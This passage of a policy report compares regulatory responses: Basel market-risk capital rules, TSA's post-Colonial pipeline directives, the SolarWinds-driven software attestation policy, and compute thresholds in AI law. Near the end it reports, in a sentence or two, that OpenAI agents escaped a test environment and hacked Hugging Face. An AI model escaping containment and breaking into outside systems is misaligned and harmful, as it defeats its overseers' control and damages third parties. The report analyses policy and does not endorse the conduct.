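Banks have serious objections, some of which would hold even if nobody had spent anything on the old systems. For example, the test that compares a model's results with the traders' can penalize well-hedged desks. If a desk's positions almost cancel out, its daily profit or loss is small, so a trivial difference in data can look like a large error. The desks that have reduced their risk the most may therefore lose permission to use their models.

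The charge for risk factors with few transactions raises a similar problem. Many corporate bonds rarely trade, though their prices usually follow those of similar bonds that do. Banks argue that a high charge discourages dealers from holding these bonds, which makes it harder for companies to borrow. The effect is plausible, but its size is hard to establish, and the banks making the argument also profit from lower capital requirements.

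The third objection is that the standard formula adds up the charges for interest rates, shares, currencies and other types of risk, as if the worst happened in all of them at once. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reports that dealers want the European Commission to add a correlation factor, so that a bank with varied holdings needs less capital. The logic is the same as in the bond example, and banks won a similar argument in 1996, when the Committee dropped a plan to make them add up VaR across categories. But UBS's exceptions in 2008 came partly from the breakdown of relationships that its model assumed, so regulators have some reason to give only limited credit for diversification.

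In 2019 the Basel Committee estimated that market risk made up only about 5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Basel Committee releases new capital standard for market risk*. For banks with small trading businesses, an expensive new modelling system may never be worthwhile.

The choices of banks that have moved to the new rules support this view. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS and the Bank of Montreal chose the standard formula and hope their regulators will follow the softer American approach. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the temporary relief of June 2026 has done little to encourage European banks to use models.

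Regulators are now adjusting the details. The EU's banking authority held a workshop in October on possible changes to the comparison test and the charge for defaults, and may publish recommendations before the end of the year (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*). Wilkes (2026) reported in December, in *Made in Europe*, that dealers want Europe to import most of the American version. In Britain, the PRA has struggled to match the American proposal. Many small differences in that proposal add up to a stronger incentive to use models (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*).

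Even so, Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, found that risk managers expect the American-inspired changes to increase the use of models only slightly, on a limited number of desks. Because expected shortfall applies only to desks that use models, most banks may go from VaR straight to a formula whose risk weights regulators fixed years earlier and will need to revise as markets change.

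## Two United States cybersecurity responses of 2021: pipelines and government software

The Basel Committee regarded its 2009 patch as temporary but set no end date. In 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also screens airline passengers, wrote one-year emergency cybersecurity rules for fuel pipelines, and it largely rewrote them when they expired. In the same month that work on those rules began, President Biden signed an executive order on the security of software that the government buys. The order had no end date, and its best-known requirement lasted until the next administration dropped it.

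### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline moves petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to the New York area and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the company found that the criminal group DarkSide had infected its office network with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. According to the law review article *Cybersecuring the Pipeline*, the ransomware encrypted files on a billing computer, and Colonial shut down the pipeline's control systems as a precaution. Fuel stopped flowing for about six days, and many filling stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up.

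TSA is responsible for the security of pipelines as well as airports, but until then it had issued only voluntary guidelines for pipelines. It did not track how many companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). It did have an emergency power, which Gorton and Gaither described to an advisory committee in *Pipeline Cyber Security Issues* (2021). The head of TSA can issue a security directive without public notice or comment if transport security requires it immediately. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. TSA also set each pipeline directive to expire about a year after it took effect.

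The first directive, issued on 28 May 2021, imposed only light requirements. Operators had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents within 12 hours and compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines. The directive applied to about 100 of the country's more than 2,200 pipeline operators, but those operators together carry 85 percent of its natural gas and hazardous liquids. By October, all of them had complied.

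### The prescriptive measures of July 2021

The second directive took effect on 26 July, eleven weeks after the attack, and was much more detailed. TSA classed its text as sensitive security information, so operators could not freely show it to the contractors and equipment makers who would have to do much of the work. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), by Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, later gave a fuller picture. It compares the December 2021 version, a slight revision of the original, with the one that replaced it.

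| Subject | Version of December 2021 | Version of July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Reset every password in office and control systems, and plan to replace equipment that does not allow it | Set a schedule for resets, and protect in other ways the components that cannot follow it |
| Logging in | Require a second form of identification that meets a named federal standard | Require a second form of identification, or other controls that reduce the risk as much |
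| Powerful accounts | Supervisors confirm with each user that the account is still needed, and check again at least every 90 days | Give people only the access they need, or explain what protects the system instead |
| Malicious software | Run antivirus scans every week | Stop unauthorised code from running |
| Security updates | Fix critical flaws that attackers are known to exploit within 15 days, and other flaws in office systems within 30. On control systems, test updates within 35 days and install them within 35 more | Follow a plan that reflects the operator's own assessment of risk, and give priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit |
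| Separate networks | Divide the networks so that control systems can keep running when the office network is down | Achieve the same result, and describe how |

Operators also had to filter out phishing emails, block internet addresses known to be malicious, and keep a list of the websites their staff often visited. According to a press report reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, the deadlines ranged from 60 to 365 days, and operators could propose alternatives for TSA to review.

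### Office rules on industrial equipment

Most of these measures are ordinary good practice for an office network. A pipeline's control systems, or operational technology, are the computers that open valves, run pumps and measure pressure. Many are simple devices that stay in service for decades, and some have no password that anyone can change. Operators had 120 days to reset the passwords on all of them. Dragos argued that many devices could not support this, and that trying could interrupt the flow or make the pipeline less safe.

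Software updates raised a similar problem. Suppose a manufacturer releases a fix in October for the controllers at a gas compressor station. Installing it means stopping the compressors, which the operator avoids in winter because people need gas for heating, so it plans the work for April. The directive's deadline for testing and installing the fix would have fallen in December. The operator would have had to put the fix on a list of exceptions and justify the delay, although waiting was the safer choice.

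Robert Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, told *Politico* that TSA had "screwed this up", according to The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*. Ron Fabela of SynSaber, another security company, complained of "kitchen sink requirements". Both companies sold to pipeline operators or hoped to, so their complaints should be treated with some caution. But TSA's own account supports them. Gorton and Gaither said in October 2021 that compliance with the second directive was high, but that many operators had asked for alternative measures or more time because the requirements were so complex.

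TSA showed drafts to the pipeline trade associations and held conference calls with reviewers, but it lacked time, and perhaps staff who knew control systems well.

Some of the measures addressed the attack that had just happened. Requiring a second form of identification would probably have stopped the attackers at Colonial's remote-access account, and a clear separation between networks might have let the company keep fuel flowing. Problems arose when TSA applied security techniques meant for office computers to equipment that the attackers had not reached.

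### The 2022 rewrite

The directive was due to expire in July 2022. In the months before, TSA worked with operators on a new version, which TSA (2022) announced would focus on performance-based measures. The new directive requires four results. Control systems and office networks must each be able to run safely if the other fails. Only people who need access should have it. The operator must watch continuously for attacks and reduce the risk from systems that lack the latest updates. Axios' *DHS rework of pipeline cybersecurity rules placates industry* (2022) called the change a win for the pipeline companies.

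Each operator writes a plan saying how and by when it will achieve these results, and TSA approves it. The old measures applied until TSA approved the plan, though an operator could count work already done under them towards it. After approval, inspectors check the operator against its own plan. The rule is therefore performance-based for the industry but quite prescriptive for each operator, which needs TSA's consent to change its plan. Changing one plan is still much easier than amending a rule for everyone.

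Performance-based rules also create work for operators. TSA (2026) reports that operators often had to revise and resubmit their first plans because they did not understand what TSA wanted or how much detail it expected. All the covered operators now have approved plans. Keeping the paperwork up to date takes each about 800 hours a year, or roughly $75,000 at TSA's wage rates, not including the cost of the security measures themselves.

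TSA has renewed the second directive five times, in July 2022, July 2023, July 2024, May 2025 and May 2026. The current version runs until 2 May 2027, according to *TSA SD Pipeline-2021-02G The Coverage Map* (2026), a guide from BlastWave, another security vendor. Only the first renewal changed the approach. The second renewal, which TSA (2023) described as a way to strengthen the industry's defences, required operators to test their measures regularly and send TSA the results. Other changes to what operators must report have been minor.

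### The permanent rule that has not arrived

TSA said in 2022 that it would replace the directives with a permanent regulation, and in November 2024 it published a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. The rule would cover about 293 companies, including 115 pipeline operators as well as railways, public transport agencies and bus companies, although the bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. The proposal keeps the 2022 approach of setting outcomes and having TSA approve each company's plan.

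The comment period closed in February 2025. By late June 2026 TSA had not issued a final rule, and the Congressional Research Service thought that the Trump administration's instructions to reduce regulation might delay it further or narrow it. TSA's renewal of the directive in May for another year also suggests further delay. The Coast Guard, part of the same department, proposed a cybersecurity rule for ports and ships in 2024 and finished it in January 2025, so a permanent rule was feasible.

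The pipeline industry is open to some regulation. Denbow (2024), testifying to a House subcommittee for the American Gas Association, said that its board passed a resolution in 2021 in favour of "reasonable cybersecurity regulations". A permanent rule would also be a safer basis for long-term investment, for the reasons Nielson gives in defence of slow procedures. But TSA has little need to hurry, because its emergency power works well enough. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld emergency cybersecurity requirements that TSA imposed on airports in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board's Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026).

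As an unplanned result of the one-year limit, a temporary rule has been in force for more than five years, and TSA decides every year whether to keep it. A final regulation would end that yearly decision, and TSA would normally have to go through public notice and comment to amend it. If TSA had made the July 2021 measures permanent, weekly antivirus scans and 35-day deadlines might have become as hard to remove as OSHA's exposure limits.

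### SolarWinds and Executive Order 14028

The second response began with an attack that did much less visible damage. SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company in 2019. They planted a tool on the computers that build Orion from its source code, and just before each build the tool replaced one file with a version containing a back door. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own certificate and sent it to customers as a routine update.

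Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates in 2020. The hackers used the back door against far fewer, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

The Biden administration spent the following months drafting an order in response, which the president signed as Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five days after the Colonial attack. Much of the order concerned the government's own networks. The part on software suppliers relied on an ingredients list for software and a set of good practices for writing it.

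A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. Modern programs contain hundreds of components written by other people, many of them free, and buyers usually cannot see which ones. In July 2021 the Commerce Department published the minimum contents of an SBOM. An SBOM must give each component's supplier, name, version, any other identifiers, and dependencies on other components, and it must record who compiled the list and when.

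The value of SBOMs became clear in December 2021, when researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component in a huge number of programs. An organisation with SBOMs for its software could search them for Log4j in minutes, while others spent weeks asking suppliers. But an SBOM would not have exposed the SolarWinds hack, because the attackers changed SolarWinds' own code and the list would still have shown the component under its usual name and version.

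The Secure Software Development Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out practices for preparing an organisation to write secure software, protecting the code from tampering, finding flaws before release and responding to those found afterwards. The practices against tampering bear directly on SolarWinds. They include protecting the computers that build the software and controlling who can change the code.

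Both techniques had been proposed before the hack was discovered. The Commerce Department had been running working groups on SBOMs since 2018, and NIST published the first version of its framework in April 2020, eight months before the discovery. The order backed both with the government's purchasing power. Because experts had already debated them, they were better developed than the measures TSA assembled in eleven weeks.

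### The attestation form

The government then had to find out whether suppliers followed the framework. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) chose self-attestation, in which suppliers sign a statement that they do. Putting this into practice took much longer than writing the order.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 |
| February 2022 | NIST publishes version 1.1 of its framework |
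| September 2022 | OMB tells agencies to collect attestations by June 2023 for critical software and September 2023 for the rest |
| June 2023 | OMB postpones both deadlines until after a common form is ready |
| March 2024 | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the final form |
| June and September 2024 | The new deadlines, first for critical software and then for the rest |
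| January 2025 | Executive Order 14144 calls for checks on attestations and a procurement rule |
| June 2025 | Executive Order 14306 removes both |
| January 2026 | OMB ends the requirement |

On the form, a company's chief executive or another authorised employee declared that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, kept records of where components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A company that could not sign for every practice had to explain how it was managing the risk and when it would comply. A false declaration could lead to prosecution. Agencies had to collect attestations but did not have to use the common form, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CISA considered 110 sets of comments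 when it wrote the form, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*.

A weakness of self-attestation is that companies may sign false statements. SolarWinds, for example, had a statement on its website before the hack that described good security practices. In 2023 the SEC sued the company, alleging that its own staff knew the statement was untrue. A judge let that claim go ahead in 2024, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

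President Biden tried to fix this weakness in his last week in office. Executive Order 14144, of 16 January 2025, called for changing federal procurement rules to require suppliers to send CISA their attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would check them, and the government would publish the results.

### Withdrawal

President Trump removed those provisions with Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025, but he kept some of the other technical work and told NIST to update its framework. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry took the removal of the procurement rule as a sign that the administration disliked the form itself.

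On 23 January 2026, OMB's director rescinded the 2022 and 2023 memos in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Under the new memo, which is barely two pages long, each agency must set its own policy based on its own assessment of risk. Agencies may still use the attestation form and require an SBOM in their contracts, but neither is mandatory.

The memo therefore ended the common attestation requirement, as the press reported, but it did not ban the form or repeal the 2021 order, which it does not mention. Executive Order 14306 did not revoke the 2021 order either. Attestation was easy to end because it was an instruction from the budget office, not a requirement of regulation or statute.

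Vought argued mainly that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real security, and that it ignored the danger of insecure hardware. The second criticism is fair, though adding hardware did not require dropping software.

The software industry's own view of the burden was milder. SAFECode, an association of software companies, had not found the attestation form especially burdensome, according to *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, which Lipner wrote for the association. It was mainly concerned that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. Lipner argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework anyway. If so, the burden fell mostly on companies without one, which were the suppliers the government had most reason to worry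 about.

### Whether either response reduced attacks

There is little public evidence on whether the pipeline directives made attacks rarer or less damaging. TSA says it will not publish the information it collects from operators, though it may use that information to study trends. In March 2025 the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, Mark Green, asked TSA to assess whether its framework was effective (Livesay, 2025, *House Homeland Security Chairman Green requests information from TSA*). In January 2024 GAO found that the federal agencies responsible for transport and three other sectors did not know how widely companies had adopted the leading practices against ransomware.

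Even with full access to the data, the effect would be hard to measure. Operators did not have to report incidents before May 2021, so there is no reliable earlier figure, and the number of reports would have risen afterwards even if attacks had not. The covered companies are the largest in the industry, which makes them more attractive targets than the others. Iliev's method for section 404, comparing companies just above and just below a threshold, would not help much because attacks that stop a pipeline are so rare that both groups would probably have had none.

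TSA can show that operators did things they might not have done otherwise. Every covered operator has an approved plan and an annual schedule of tests. These are measures of effort, but separating office and control networks addresses something close to what went wrong at Colonial, so it has probably reduced the chance of a similar shutdown.

The attestation policy has even less evidence for or against it. Agencies had been collecting the forms for only about nineteen months, and a signed form shows only what a company claims. Vought called the process unproven in his memo but cited no evaluation. The checks in Executive Order 14144 would at least have shown whether the claims were true, but the administration had cancelled them seven months earlier.

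### The effect of an expiry date

The one-year limit probably sped up the pipeline rewrite, because TSA had to issue something in July 2022 and critics had a deadline for seeking changes. But there were other reasons. TSA could issue the new version without a public comment period, and it had only about 100 companies to satisfy, many of which had already asked for alternative measures or more time. It had also amended the directive twice in December 2021, before any expiry date required it.

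Nothing in the software policy forced a similar decision. In 2023 OMB moved the deadlines, clarified which software the policy covered and added guidance on suppliers that could not attest to every practice, but it kept self-attestation. The first attempt to add checks came more than three and a half years after the order, which left the administration that wanted them too little time to carry them out. The new administration could then repair the policy, which it had not written, or drop it.

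A one-year limit on the 2021 order would have caused a different problem. The order would have expired in May 2022, before OMB had told agencies to collect attestations and almost two years before the attestation form was final. TSA's directive took effect within weeks, so a year was enough to learn that parts of it did not work. A rule that needs three years to reach the companies it covers cannot be evaluated as quickly.

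Neither policy became locked in, but companies kept much of what they had built. Pipeline operators carried their existing measures into their new plans. Software suppliers had set up secure-development programmes, ways of collecting evidence for the form, and tools that generate SBOMs. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) points out that agencies can now write their own requirements, so a company that prepared for one form may have to meet several sets of requirements. Suppliers that have already done the work therefore have a reason to want a common standard back.

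Many software makers will need SBOMs anyway. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most products with software to draw one up from December 2027. In the United States, the December 2022 spending law, which also removed the phrase about animal tests from the drug statute, requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA an SBOM. Withdrawing that requirement would take another act of Congress, not just an OMB memo.

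## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Unlike the pipeline and software rules of 2021, which followed attacks, the first AI laws to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, followed alarm about a new technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Thousands of people then signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs. By the end of 2023, the United States and the European Union had each settled on a compute threshold. Because no AI model had caused a disaster, these laws are a test of whether haste alone can lock in an immature metric.

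### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted to identify, before release, the few models capable enough to help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks. Nobody had a reliable test for such abilities in 2023, but the operations used to train a model are easy to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

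Heim and Koessler list other advantages. A company can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and the owner of the chips can confirm the figure without learning the company's secrets. Cheating is hard because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies.

In 2023, training compute was also a good guide to capability. Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to do better at other tasks. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the most capable models were usually those trained with the most compute.

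In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible starting point for regulation, and the White House adopted the same figure three months later. The European Commission's original AI Act proposal, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the last weeks of talks, which ended in December 2023.

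### The thresholds in American and European law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered models trained with computing power "greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" (calculations with whole numbers or decimals). Companies had to tell the government when they trained such a model, how they protected its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what they found when they tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a fifth of the main threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

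Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

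After the federal order ended, states acted on their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to developers whose revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

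The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed the same pattern in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

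Biden's order, which introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, lasted less than fifteen months, but state legislators copied the number into statutes, where it is harder to change.

### How the metric aged

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, which compounds to 216-fold over the three years from October 2023. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would take about 5 × 10²³ in October 2026, about a twentieth of the European threshold. A developer who stayed just under 10²⁶ operations in October 2026 could build what would have taken about 2 × 10²⁸ in October 2023.

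The rate is uncertain. An earlier estimate was closer to threefold a year, which gives about 4 × 10²⁴, still below both the American and European thresholds.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10²⁶ operations. If they do, California's law still covers Anthropic as a company, but the company does not have to publish a report on each of the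 smaller models.

Lawmakers' method of counting operations has held up better than the thresholds they set. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, scored about the same on Anthropic's measure of pre-training but rose from 130 to 140 on its index of capabilities. The California law and a passage in the EU Act's preamble count all stages of training. A law that counted only pre-training would have missed much of the new compute used in later stages.

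Thresholds in dollars can drift too. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the cost of a 10²⁶ run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that price, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cost test would have more than tripled the effective threshold without a legislative vote. Costs seem to have fallen faster than projected, since the article reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

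A model can also be risky for reasons unrelated to its size. When SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than similar American models.

### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and proposed using it as an initial filter. Companies above the threshold would have to notify the government and test their models, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly separates the initial filter from the choice of safeguards, and describes compute as even further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are. On this view, the European and American rules of 2023 were mostly well designed, because crossing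 the threshold led mainly to reporting and testing.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since a mistake only leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar complaint in October 2026 that the 10²⁵ threshold in a draft federal bill would eventually cover startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

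The defense that a compute threshold is only an initial filter is weaker when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because that model then avoids the tests the threshold would trigger. Kaplan's figures suggest that such misses are now the more serious problem. The EU partly addresses them by letting the Commission designate individual models, but California's law has no equivalent.

Updating the threshold is also complicated, and Heim and Koessler give reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms make a given level of capability possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper computing and better algorithms also bring more small companies over any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

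Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of capability, the threshold has to fall about sixfold a year, and it would soon apply to universities and small startups. If the aim is to watch the few leading developers, it should track the amount of compute they use. Lawmakers in 2023 did not have to choose, since both aims covered nearly the same few models.

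### Who can change the numbers

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | The Commerce Department, or the president | No; revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | No |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, plus $500 million revenue for the main duties | The legislature, with yearly advice | No; first advice due in January 2027 |
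| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶, plus $500 million revenue | The legislature | Revenue test replaced cost test; 10²⁶ kept |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in California | The legislature | No |

Biden's order was the easiest to adjust. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the 10²⁶ threshold applied only until the department defined them. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept the threshold, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

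The EU's legislators also expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. Even so, the Commission has left the threshold at 10²⁵. It has issued guidance on related questions, for example that a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the original compute.

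In 2026 the EU amended the Act itself but left the compute threshold unchanged. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Parliament and the member states moved the dates to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. Many companies faced the deadline for high-risk uses and wanted it moved. The threshold has no deadline, and a company whose model falls just below it has no reason to ask for a lower one.

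California considered two more flexible designs before it settled on the present one. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the amendments that replaced this power with an annual report by the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. Legislators may have had a good reason, since the definition determines who can face penalties, and many people think elected representatives should decide that. But as a result, the compute threshold, the number most likely to become outdated, is set in statute, one of the highest instrument levels.

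The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the first report. The criteria for this lookback review probably favour keeping the existing metric. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler found much the same advantages in training compute, so the department is more likely to suggest a new number than a new metric.

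The department must also take account of widely accepted national and international standards, which is a reason to keep the 10²⁶ threshold because New York and Illinois use it too. Each state that adopts this threshold makes it more convenient for the next to do the same, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. A state that changed its threshold alone would give developers a second list of covered models to maintain.

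*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended ways to adapt thresholds over time, including replacing the metric itself if necessary. SB 53 allows for that in principle, since the department may recommend any change to the definitions.

### California reopens its law

California began to revise SB 53 before the law's first scheduled review, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The compute threshold did not cause this gap. The law defines a reportable incident largely by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody can fall outside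 it.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include baseline standards for all AI companies, continuing independent testing and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

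If the new standards apply to all companies, the 10²⁶ threshold will matter less in California. The speed of the revision is some evidence against lock-in, at least for the law as a whole, but legislators will again be writing under pressure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, warns that acting prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. It predicts that early decisions, such as which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

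### Defining coverage by capability or by developer

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to cover models according to what they can do. The EU Act already does this in principle, because its compute threshold is only a presumption about capabilities. In practice, a regulator can test a model only after a company has trained it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Companies have published capability thresholds, but these differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or check whether a model has crossed one. Common thresholds would have to start from something measurable, which could be the harm a regulator expects from misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the observed rate of progress for AI that automates AI research.

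Other measures also have weaknesses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Unlike a count of operations, loss accounts for better algorithms. Kaplan replied that it leaves out reinforcement learning, and that limiting loss could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of a model's final capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. It would also give independent evaluators access to laboratories. Both proposals are meant for companies to adopt themselves. A legislature adopting Anthropic's version would need to decide who runs the tests and what happens when the results conflict.

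Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law should cover companies instead of models. They suggested covering any company whose annual spending on AI research and development passes a set amount, for example $1 billion. A company would then stay covered even if its next model took far fewer operations to train, and it would know in advance that it was covered. The approach could miss a small company that distils a powerful model cheaply. For the leading developers, though, it deals with the problem of thresholds going out of date better than any adjustment to the 10²⁶-operation threshold could.

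The main duties in California's SB 53 depend on revenue, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms keep improving, a company with billions in revenue and some of the world's best models could eventually fall outside the law completely. Only the legislature can remove the compute condition for large companies, though a short amendment would be enough. The law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too soon to call the compute threshold locked in. A spending or revenue test would also need updating eventually, like the SEC's $700 million threshold from 2005.

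## The United States response to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, prompted the next round of federal rule-making in 2026, after the general alarm of 2023. In under four months the Trump administration issued an executive order, imposed and then lifted export controls on Anthropic, and signed a voluntary agreement with six companies.

### A warning from the developer

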